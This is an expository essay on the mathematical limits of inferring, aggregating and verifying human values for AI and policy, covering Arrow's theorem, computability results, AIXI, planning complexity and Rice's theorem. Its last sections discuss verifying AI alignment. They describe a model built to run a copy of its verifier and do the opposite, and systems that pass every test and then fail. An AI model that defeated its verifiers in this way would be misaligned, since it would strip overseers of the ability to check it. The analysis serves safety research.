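In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases, so the person's behaviour is p(R). They assume an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

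Even then, any reward function R fits any behaviour if the observer pairs it with a planner p that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. If one pair of p and R explains the behaviour, their opposites are an especially troublesome alternative, because they explain it too. They describe a person who wants the reverse and always acts against those wants. A doctor who gives the medicine to the patients it helps most may want to help people and choose well, or may want to help as little as possible and get every choice wrong.

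A machine that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann build on a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the evidence and makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the explanation that the doctor is malicious but incompetent is almost as simple as the explanation that the doctor is kind and competent. Some empty explanations are also very short, such as the claim that people want nothing and merely behave as they do.

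They argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the empty ones because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include the strength of the bias in each case.

This part of the argument is a conjecture and may be wrong. People's behaviour comes from brains that have aims and make plans, so the shortest description of the behaviour might already include a sensible account of those aims and plans. If it does, the empty explanations would be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they contain a description of the behaviour.

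The reversed explanation would remain, however. Two minus signs that cancel out in a physical theory do no harm, because the predictions stay the same. But a machine that serves people takes the reward function out of the explanation and acts on it alone, so if the sign is wrong, the machine works against them. Armstrong's post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that the purpose of attributing preferences to people in this setting is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do.

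The machine therefore needs assumptions that observation cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, for example, would rule out the malicious doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, could suffice. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

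An observer might also look for evidence inside the person. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this would work only if a variable labelled "card estimate" stood for an estimate based on the cards. With a human Alice, the observer would have to work out what her brain states stand for, which is the grounding problem again.

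A regulator could ask the patient why he misses his tests. If he says he forgets and would like a reminder, it makes sense to send one. But his answer is still behaviour, and believing it means assuming that he is sincere and knows his own reasons. Language models are trained on a huge number of such explanations, along with people's regrets and complaints about each other, so they may have learned many of the assumptions that people share.

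People do not share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other research, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the patient answers that he knows the risk and would rather not spend a day each month in hospital, some officials will call that a reasonable choice and others a mistake. Watching him longer would not settle their disagreement, but the regulator has to take a side when it decides whether to make the test compulsory.

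## Computing a ranking for a whole society

Even if every patient's values formed a computable function and a machine had all these functions, the machine would still have to combine them to choose the medicine rule. A social welfare function is a procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one ranking for the society. Some sets of reasonable conditions rule out every such procedure, and others allow only procedures that no algorithm can carry out.

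### Arrow's theorem

Three members of the regulator's board rank three possible rules for the medicine:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Early-stage first | Sickest first | Lottery |
| Ben | Sickest first | Lottery | Early-stage first |
| Carla | Lottery | Early-stage first | Sickest first |

Anna and Carla prefer "early-stage first" to "sickest first". Anna and Ben prefer "sickest first" to the lottery. Ben and Carla prefer the lottery to "early-stage first". The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which every rule loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. If the chair holds a vote between two of the rules and then another between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the chair can determine the result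 by choosing which rule enters last.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered procedures that always produce a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings people submit, and set three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
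- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

With finitely many people and at least three options, no procedure meets all three conditions.

Independence is the least obvious of them. The Borda count, which violates it, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three people rank "early-stage first" above "sickest first" and put the lottery last, while two people rank "sickest first" above the lottery and put "early-stage first" last. "Sickest first" wins by seven points to six. If those two people move the lottery to last place, "early-stage first" wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about which of these two options is better.

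Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, sets out a proof of Arrow's theorem by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann that uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any two options x and y, society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group does. Under unanimity and independence, whenever a society divides into two groups, one of them is decisive. If two groups are decisive, the people who belong to both also form a decisive group.

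Condorcet's circle explains the last point. Suppose that doctors are decisive and so are parents, and that people rank the rules like this:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Doctors who are parents | Lottery, early-stage first, sickest first |
| Other doctors | Early-stage first, sickest first, lottery |
| Other parents | Sickest first, lottery, early-stage first |
| Everyone else | Sickest first, early-stage first, lottery |

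Society ranks "early-stage first" above "sickest first" because all doctors do, and it ranks the lottery above "early-stage first" because all parents do. Society's ranking is transitive, so it must also put the lottery above "sickest first". Only the doctors who are parents prefer the lottery to "sickest first", so they have got their way against everybody else. A further argument from unanimity and independence extends this result from one pair of options to every pair.

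The rest of the proof is repeated halving. In a society of eight, one half is decisive, then one half of that half, and after three divisions a single person is decisive and is therefore the dictator.

### Infinitely many individuals

If the society is infinite, the halving can go on forever. Peter Fishburn used this in 1970 to show that an infinite society can have a procedure that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Under such a procedure, any group that leaves out only finitely many individuals is decisive. If the individuals are numbered, the procedure must also make either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered ones decisive, and it must make all such choices consistently. Fishburn's proof shows that a consistent set of choices exists without specifying one. It relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a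 rule for making them.

Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, finds infinite societies in ordinary policy problems, even though no country has infinitely many voters. One such society consists of all the people who will ever live. Another can have only a few people, if they face infinitely many possible states of the world.

Mihara's example is close to the medicine rule. An agency has to adopt a policy for a new medicine, such as "prescription only" or "experimental use only on nonhumans". The experts it consults do not want to give definite answers because too much is uncertain, so the agency asks what they would prefer in each possible state of the world. A state specifies, for example, the benefits of research over the next dozen years if the agency allows only experimental use, and the number of lives lost over the next decade if it is permissive. Mihara assumes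 there is an endless list of such states.

Each expert in each state then counts as a separate individual, so even five experts make up an infinite society. An expert can still answer in a sentence, such as "I prefer prescription-only in every state where it causes fewer than 500 deaths". The experts do not have to estimate how likely each state is, and nobody has to compare the strength of their preferences in different states.

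### What a computable procedure requires

Mihara asks whether a planner, who may be "a human or machine", could carry out one of Fishburn's procedures. For any two policies x and y, the planner receives short programs that identify which individuals prefer x, which prefer y and which are indifferent. A procedure is pairwise computable if, for every pair of policies, some algorithm can always work out from these programs whether society prefers x to y. The requirement is modest because each pair may have its own algorithm. Mihara proves that any pairwise computable procedure that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator.

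The proof shows that a procedure without a dictator could be used to solve the halting problem. Under such a procedure, no finite group is decisive, because repeatedly halving such a group would lead to a dictator. Any group that leaves out only finitely many individuals must therefore be decisive.

For any computer program P, suppose individual n prefers x to y if P stops within n steps, and y to x otherwise. Anyone can find out what individual n prefers by running P for n steps. If P stops at step 1,000, everyone from number 1,000 onwards prefers x, so society must prefer x. If P never stops, everyone prefers y, so by unanimity society must prefer y. Society's preference therefore shows whether P ever stops. An algorithm that always found this preference would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

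In the medicine example, a dictator is one expert in one state. A computable procedure might have to follow the third expert's opinion about what to do if the policy causes exactly 212 deaths, and overrule every other opinion that conflicts with it. A procedure with a dictator can still be non-computable. Mihara describes one that uses a non-computable method to settle the cases in which the dictator is indifferent.

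Mihara also gives a moral reason to want a computable procedure. Such a procedure produces the same result whoever carries it out and leaves no room for an official's personal judgement, so it expresses the idea of due process.

Mihara presents the theorem as support for Hayek, who thought that assuming one mind has all the relevant information trivialised the problem of planning. Mihara's planner has all that information and still fails. But this support is limited, because the planner fails only when there are infinitely many individuals. If the agency considered only a thousand states, the computational problem would disappear, but the nurse's knowledge of buses and floods would be as scattered as before.

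### Help from an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of one kind, including questions that no algorithm can answer. Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives the planner an oracle that determines whether a program picks out finitely or infinitely many individuals. With it, the planner can carry out a procedure that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions.

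The planner goes through a list of all the groups that programs can identify, and keeps a reference group that at first contains everyone. For each group on the list, the planner asks the oracle whether that group shares infinitely many members with the reference group. If so, the group counts as a majority, and the reference group shrinks to the members they share. Otherwise, the group is not a majority, and the reference group stays the same. Society prefers x to y if the individuals who prefer x form a majority in this sense.

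Suppose the list begins with the even-numbered individuals, followed by those whose numbers are multiples of three. The even-numbered individuals count as a majority, and the reference group shrinks to them. The multiples of three share 6, 12, 18 and so on with that group, so they also count as a majority, although two-thirds of all individuals are not among them. The odd-numbered individuals can never be a majority. If they had come first on the list, they would have counted as a majority and the even-numbered individuals would not.

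No individual is a dictator, but ever smaller infinite groups can determine the society's ranking. Kirman and Sondermann called this an "invisible dictator". Mihara replies that when the individuals are experts in possible states, the procedure can be seen as ignoring unlikely states. This defence would work if the list ordered groups by how likely the states were, but nothing in the construction ensures that. The result shows only that ranking policies is no harder than telling finite groups from infinite ones, which no algorithm can do in general, so Mihara warns that it does not make the procedure computable in the absolute sense.

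Eastaugh's paper measures the difficulty in another way, using reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Arrow's theorem needs only a weak system that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. Fishburn's result, for societies whose individuals, groups and sets of preferences can all be put in infinite lists, needs an axiom guaranteeing that some non-computable sets exist. That axiom is much weaker than the full axiom of choice, and standard theorems about sequences of real numbers also need it.

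Eastaugh also shows that the problem can be computable even with infinitely many individuals. In some infinite societies, all but finitely many individuals agree on how any two policies compare, and a computable procedure can follow them. But Eastaugh constructs another infinite society, with more varied disagreements, in which every procedure without a dictator would solve the halting problem. That society contains far fewer groups than Mihara's, so the limit does not depend on admitting every group that a program can identify.

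### Ranking endless futures

Future generations raise a related problem. Suppose the regulator must decide how freely doctors may prescribe a last-resort antibiotic, knowing that heavy use now breeds resistant bacteria later. Each policy leads to an endless stream such as (1, 1, 0, 1, …), with a 1 for each generation that has a working antibiotic and a 0 for each that does not. The regulator wants to rank these streams.

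Two conditions seem fair. Finite anonymity means that a stream is neither better nor worse if finitely many generations swap places, so (1, 0, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, 1, …) tie. The strong Pareto condition means that a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses, so (1, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than both. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) traces the idea of equal regard for all generations to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness.

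Neither condition ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Each stream is better for some generations, and turning one into the other requires moving infinitely many generations. Adding up the numbers doesn't help, because both totals are infinite. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some rankings satisfy both conditions and compare every pair of streams. His proof uses the axiom of choice, so it does not produce a ranking that anyone could apply.

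Zame proved that this is unavoidable. The argument is simplest for streams of zeros and ones. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies both conditions, and build two streams by tossing a fair coin for every generation. Suppose also that the first stream has a definite probability of ranking above the second.

Swapping finitely many generations in either stream does not change which one ranks higher. By a theorem of probability, any property of two random streams that is unaffected by all such swaps has probability 0 or 1. Each stream is equally likely to rank above the other, and these two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0. The two streams therefore tie with probability 1, which implies that some stream z ties with almost all streams.

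We can now reverse the first generation's result in every stream. A reversed fair coin toss is still fair, so almost all the reversed streams also tie with z. But by the Pareto condition, each reversal makes a stream strictly better or strictly worse, so a stream and its reversal cannot both tie with z. The assumption was therefore wrong, and the ranking is too irregular for the probability to exist.

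Mathematicians call a set "non-measurable" if it is irregular in this way. Nobody can prove that a non-measurable set of real numbers exists using only the standard axioms of set theory and the weak form of choice that economists normally use, so nobody can prove from them that the ranking exists either. Zame adds that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that any explicitly defined ranking satisfies both conditions. A program that ranked all streams would define a ranking explicitly, so its programmers could never prove that the ranking met both conditions.

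Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. The proof assumes a Pareto condition that is weaker in one respect, since it guarantees an improvement only when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Lauwers shows that a complete ranking would give a way to colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue so that no infinite set has all its infinite subsets in one colour.

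To colour a set such as {3, 5, 9, 14, …}, Lauwers builds two streams from it. Generations 3–4 and 9–13 have the antibiotic in the first stream, generations 5–8 have it in the second, and the pattern continues to alternate. The set is red if the second stream ranks above the first, and blue otherwise. The existence of such a colouring also depends on a strong form of choice. Lauwers therefore concludes that any ranking that satisfies both conditions is incomplete or has no explicit description.

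### The correction to Zame

The first theorem in Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* is false. It states that any strict ranking that treats generations equally leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in a correction to the paper. They slightly change Svensson's construction to obtain a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions and in which almost no pairs tie.

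The mistake was to use the coin-toss argument without assuming that the probabilities exist. Zame showed that neither the pairs in which the first stream ranks higher nor the pairs in which the second ranks higher contain a measurable set of positive size. The two collections together could still contain one, unless both are measurable. The later proofs assume that they are, in order to derive a contradiction. Greinecker and Nielsen confirm that those later theorems, which form the core of the paper, are correct. Equal treatment of generations therefore need not make a ranking indecisive, but a complete ranking that treats generations equally and respects the Pareto condition still has no explicit description that anyone could prove correct.

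### Finite tables

A machine can still compute a ranking for the board. Mihara points out that with a fixed, finite set of people and options, any procedure can be written as a finite table and is therefore computable. If nine board members each rank three rules without ties, there are 6<sup>9</sup>, or about ten million, combinations of rankings, and a table can list society's ranking for each. For 6,000 patients, the number of combinations has 4,669 digits, so nobody could store the table, but a program can count votes without one.

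Mihara's limit does not apply to a finite society, but Arrow's does. Every procedure in such a table still has a dictator or breaks another of Arrow's conditions. The regulator could use the Borda count and give up independence, or use majority voting and accept that majorities may prefer rule A to B, B to C and C to A. It could also ask patients to rate the rules instead of ranking them, but it would have to assume that a nine from one patient means the same as a nine from another.

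To make the society finite, the agency in Mihara's example would have to limit the number of states. It could count lives only up to the country's population, which loses nothing, and round the benefits of research to the nearest million dollars, which loses very little. Limiting the number of future generations is a bigger sacrifice.

### Other ways to rank the future

Four methods give different answers about the same three pairs of streams:

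| Method | (1, 1, 1, 1, …) or (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 0, 1, 1, …) or (0, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) or (0, 1, 0, 1, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the first 40 generations | First is better | Neither | Neither |
| Discount later generations | First is better | First is better | First is better |
| Overtaking | First is better | Neither | Neither |
| Long-run average | Neither | Neither | Neither |

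Adding up the first 40 generations covers about a thousand years and treats everyone in that period equally. Later generations count for nothing, so a policy that saved the antibiotic for 40 generations and then lost it for ever would tie with one that saved it permanently.

Discounting, the usual choice in practice, gives each generation less weight than the one before, which keeps the totals finite. Nesje and Piacquadio (2026) describe large families of tractable criteria that combine different attitudes to time and to inequality. Discounting violates finite anonymity, as the middle column shows. At 2 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 20,000 deaths in 500 years. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", and *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* concludes that economics provides no prima facie case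 for a positive rate between generations on most policy issues. A regulator could still defend a small discount because later generations may never exist, a reason that does not treat their welfare as less important.

Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. This satisfies both fairness conditions but leaves many pairs unranked. It almost never ranks two streams of coin tosses, because the lead keeps switching between them. Real choices are often easier to rank. For example, a policy that helps one generation and harms none ranks higher. In the remaining cases somebody has to choose without a ranking, as the board did when it found neither of two medicine rules better. The long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens to only finitely many generations, so it violates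 the strong Pareto condition as well as being incomplete.

A computable ranking can even be complete if it covers only streams that eventually repeat the same pattern forever. To compare two of them, a program tracks how far the first stream's running total is ahead of the second's. If the lead grows without limit, the stream that is ahead wins. Otherwise, the program uses the average lead. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the lead alternates between one and zero and averages a half, so the first stream wins. This method satisfies both conditions. It cannot handle every conceivable future, but forecasters usually describe a limited period and then assume that things carry on in the same way.

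### Whether people do any better

All these limits apply to human legislators too. Arrow's theorem applies to a procedure no matter who carries it out. By the Church–Turing thesis, Mihara's limit also applies to a committee that follows a fixed procedure. Mihara leaves open whether people have some other way to tell finite groups from infinite ones, but sees no strong reason to think they always can. An official could decide each case by personal judgement, but the result would depend on which official decided, and the society would lose the due process that a computable procedure provides. For future generations, no parliament could write down the complete ranking that Zame and Lauwers describe.

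Parliaments do not need a complete ranking because they vote on a few proposals at a time. A machine could help them by drafting a few proposals at a time and putting them to a vote. It would need rules about the order of the votes, because with preferences like Anna's, Ben's and Carla's, it could otherwise determine the winner by choosing the order.

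## Whether the best rule can be found and checked by computation

Suppose the regulator has settled every dispute about values and has a single score for outcomes, such as years of healthy life with a bonus for treating the worst-off. A machine still has to find the rule whose outcomes score highest, and somebody then has to check that the rule, or the software that applies it, does what it should. Mathematicians have proved limits on both tasks, but most apply to methods that must work in every possible case, and the regulator needs a method that works only in its own.

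### An ideal agent in an unknown world

To score a rule, a machine has to predict what will happen under it, including how doctors will respond. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts knowing nothing about its world and learns to get as much reward as possible. It can be used to study what finding the best policy would involve if computing power were unlimited.

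AIXI considers every world whose behaviour a program could generate. Each world starts with a weight that roughly halves with each extra bit in its program, so a 10-bit program counts about eight times as much as a 13-bit one. Worlds gain weight if they predict AIXI's observations well and lose it otherwise. Before each action, AIXI works out the weighted average of future reward across all these worlds for every course of action, and takes the first step of the course with the highest average.

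Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, somebody could write a world that contains a copy of that program. In this world, the agent would receive no reward as long as it did exactly what the copy would do, and the maximum reward for ever once it did anything else. The world is itself a program, so it is on AIXI's list of possible worlds with some weight, say one in a million.

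The agent follows its own program and receives no reward, so the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below one millionth of the maximum. But the trap world has predicted every observation with certainty, so its weight has not fallen, and deviating from the program has an expected reward of at least one millionth of the maximum. The best action is therefore to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the agent's program always picks the best action. The regulator would be in this position if doctors knew its software completely and cooperated only when it did something the software would never do.

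Some functions are more uncomputable than others. A function is limit computable if a program that keeps revising its answer eventually gets as close as anyone likes to the right one, even if nobody can tell when. Leike and Hutter consider this the minimum requirement for a useful ideal. AIXI's original definition can fail to meet it because the agent has to recognise exact ties between actions, which raises the same problem as comparing two endless decimals. It can also fail because the definition ignores rewards in futures that come to an end.

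If the agent may take any action within a small margin of the best, and counts rewards in every future, its behaviour becomes limit computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a correct answer. A regulator with such a program could read off a rule at any time, but would never know whether more computing would change it.

The best behaviour is much easier to approximate for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its world, as long as that world never ends and the agent discounts later rewards by a computable formula. A program can then get within any chosen margin of the best behaviour and stop, because it can ignore everything after some date. At a discount of 10 per cent a year, all the years after the 44th carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to consider every possible world. A regulator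 that compares 50 definite models of how doctors behave avoids this problem, but all 50 may be wrong.

### Planning with incomplete information

A planner who knows all the probabilities may still be unable to see the current situation. The regulator cannot look at patients' livers and has to infer damage from blood tests that sometimes mislead. Computer scientists call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem when the planner has no fixed deadline.

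In the simplest case, the planner observes nothing after the start, so a plan is just a list of actions. The problem is to decide whether any list reaches the goal with a probability above, say, 90 per cent. A program can calculate the probability for any given list, so it can try the lists from shortest to longest and stop at the first that exceeds this threshold. If no list does, the search never ends, and no algorithm can detect every such case. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out, planning with observations includes this case, so it is undecidable too.

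Accepting a nearly optimal plan makes the problem computable only in some cases. According to a survey in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), the approximate problem is still undecidable in general for a planner who observes nothing and has an endless future, although researchers have found a decidable special case. If the planner discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, a program can find a plan within a fixed margin of the best by again ignoring everything after some date and comparing the finitely many plans that remain. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* states that algorithms cannot find near-optimal plans with discounting, which cannot be right when the rate and margin are fixed. However, even with discounting, no algorithm can always determine whether the best plan's value exceeds an exact threshold.

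A deadline makes the problem decidable, but it may still be hard. Suppose a patient has a blood test every month for a year, and after each good or bad result the doctor continues or stops the medicine. A full plan must cover 8,190 possible series of results, so there are 2<sup>8,190</sup> plans. A program can avoid trying them all by working backwards from the last month. But the number of possible series doubles with every extra month, so this method would fail for a ten-year plan that depended on the whole history.

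### A bill with thirty optional clauses

Some problems are hard even when nothing is hidden or uncertain. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces them with a salad bar that offers 30 ingredients. A committee that can include any combination of 30 optional clauses in a bill likewise has 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible packages with at least one clause.

Scoring each clause separately and keeping the good ones takes only 30 steps, but it ignores how clauses interact. For example, a clause that makes clinics decide within a week may be good, and so may one that requires a specialist's opinion, but together they may lead clinics to reject anyone whose specialist is on holiday.

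The committee could instead score every package. At one a second, this would take 34 years. A computer that scored a billion packages a second would need about one second for 30 clauses, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the last case, which is the figure for one package a second.)

Whether there is a quicker way depends on how the packages' scores are related. If they are unrelated, the committee has to score every package, because any it has not scored might be the best. Usually, though, the scores are related. Suppose each clause has its own score and each of the 435 pairs of clauses has a bonus or a penalty. These 465 numbers determine the score of every package, and an algorithm might use them to find the best one quickly. Nobody has found an algorithm that does so for every such bill, however many clauses it has.

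Most computer scientists think no fast algorithm exists, because they believe P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which an algorithm can confirm a "yes" that quickly when given a suitable solution. "Is there a package that scores at least 100?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the scores of a proposed package. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

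The intractability of the committee's problem therefore rests on the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which was still unproved in December 2026, whereas the undecidability of the halting problem is a theorem. If P equals NP, the committee's problem is tractable.

Stenseke finds similar obstacles in the three main families of ethical theory:

| Theory | What a machine would have to do | Sources of difficulty |
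|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choose the action with the best results | Combinations of actions, uncertain causes, hidden information |
| Deontology | Follow general moral rules | Logical inference, the meaning of words, other people's strategies |
| Virtue ethics | Learn to act as a good person would | The amount of experience that learning requires |

How hard it is to calculate the probability of an event depends on how its causes are connected. In a general network of causes and effects, calculating the exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. But if the causes form a chain, in which each event depends only on the one before, the calculation is easy.

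Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The results support this if "perfect" means quickly finding the best option in every possible case, a standard nobody expects a parliament to meet. Stenseke applies the same analysis to human morality, and accepts that knowledge, experience or a different strategy may produce a good answer to a problem that is intractable in general.

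### Checking whether software obeys a rule

Suppose the regulator has chosen its rule, and clinics want to use software to apply it. The regulator wants to know in advance whether the software will ever give the medicine to a patient with a damaged liver. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general method for finding this out.

The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "never releases a dose to a patient with a damaged liver". The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 1,000 lines of code", because two programs of different lengths can give the same outputs for the same inputs.

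The proof for the liver rule turns a perfect checker into a solution to the halting problem. Take any program P, and build an allocation program Q that receives a patient's file and a queue number n. Q works as follows:

1. It runs P for n steps.
2. If P has not stopped by then, Q applies the liver rule correctly.
3. If P has stopped, Q releases a dose whatever the file says.

Q obeys the rule for every possible patient if and only if P never stops. If P stops at step 40,000, for example, Q handles the first 39,999 patients correctly and then gives the medicine to everybody, including people with damaged livers. We could therefore use a checker that was always right about programs like Q to find out whether any given program stops, and no algorithm can do that.

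The argument works only if the queue of patients is endless. With 6,000 patients, the regulator could run Q on every file. It could also reject Q without running it, because allocation software doesn't need to run an unrelated program. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. It allows one that approves some safe programs, rejects some unsafe ones and answers "don't know" about the rest. A regulator that also refused the "don't know" programs would turn away some safe ones but would never approve an unsafe one.

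### Software built to pass the check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. The paper assumes that a "judge" already exists, a program that determines whether any given output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can determine for every AI model whether the judge would accept all of that model's outputs. The paper describes a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs the copy on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

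They conclude that developers should build models whose alignment follows from their design, rather than try to certify arbitrary models. The simplest such design is a filter, in which the judge examines each output the AI model proposes. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed one that the judge is known to accept.

In the medicine example, the judge could check that a patient's file contains a normal liver test from the past month, and the fixed output could be "refer to a doctor". The system would then never release a dose without such a test on file, however often the model was wrong. The proof takes a few lines and does not require understanding the model. Rice's theorem therefore does not prevent designers from proving such a guarantee about a particular system, if they plan for it.

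Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. Nobody has an exact test for "no reasonable alternative", so the filter can enforce the liver rule but not the exception for late-stage patients. The filter also relies on the file being accurate.

An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that the guarantee may fail when a program runs the model repeatedly, as AI agents do, because the judge examines only one output at a time. For instance, the judge might accept each of 2,001 decisions to release a dose when the regulator has only 2,000 doses. A judge that counted the doses already released would prevent this, but its designers would have to anticipate the problem.

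The earlier version also claims that if a system always stops, its alignment becomes decidable. The program Q is a counterexample, because it stops for every patient and its obedience is still undecidable in general. A fixed time limit, which Melo and colleagues also suggest, makes the claim true, since a program that stops within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input. But trying every possible input would be infeasible, because a file of only 40 eight-bit characters can have about 10<sup>96</sup> different contents. The proof about the filter avoids this search because it covers all files at once.

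### The claim that general AI cannot be verified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses similar mathematics to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that a general AI can never be verifiably safe. The paper takes a general AI to be a system that can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction. It uses Rice's theorem for systems with unlimited inputs and, for finite systems, a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

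Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search could, in principle, certify any one fixed, finite system. The regulator has one system to certify, so the result about all configurations does not apply. The search might take far too long, but that makes the problem intractable at worst. A proof based on the system's design may avoid the search.

The paper's more original argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain methods of rewriting, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status, and it is sound. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this does not follow from the proof.

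Allocation software could rewrite its scheduling code every night but always leave the liver filter in place. Its decisions may keep changing forever, but a short proof shows that it will never release a dose without a normal liver test on file. The same method of rewriting might ruin other programs, but that doesn't affect the proof for this one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting how a system may change itself can avoid the theorem, and counts this as a loss of generality. That loss seems small for software that hands out a medicine.

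The paper also argues that for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all and fails on the next input. If the regulator tests queue numbers up to 5,000, the software may go wrong at 5,001. This is a serious worry about large AI models, since developers learn about their behaviour mainly by testing them. The paper then claims that any verifier that finishes must have such a blind spot because it can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, but a verifier can also read the program. Anyone who sees that a program doubles whole numbers knows that its output is always even, without testing every number.

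The same reply applies to the paper's argument about supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only another general AI could fully check a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own, and so on without end. But a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than the system that finds them. The paper discusses requiring an AI system to attach a proof of safety to every action, and notes that the system then could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long.

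Gumbau Mezquita states that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle. A regulator deciding whether to approve one piece of software mainly needs to answer that question.

### From the halting problem to moral agency

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues from the halting problem that machines that learn moral principles from examples cannot reason morally as people do and are not moral agents. Passamonti treats moral problems as questions for an algorithm and imagines a military drone that has to choose what to do. Since no program can predict in every case whether a computation will finish, the drone might never reach a decision.

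The halting problem rules out a machine that could determine, for every moral question put to an algorithm, whether the algorithm would ever answer, but it does not imply that any particular drone will fail to reach an answer. Engineers can also set a time limit, after which the drone holds its fire. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide, but people can also deliberate without reaching a conclusion. Even if Passamonti's argument succeeded, a machine might not need to be a moral agent to work out which patients should receive a medicine first.

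In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also argue from undecidability, claiming that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI systems. But undecidability alone would not make misalignment inevitable, since a system can be aligned even if no general method could confirm it.

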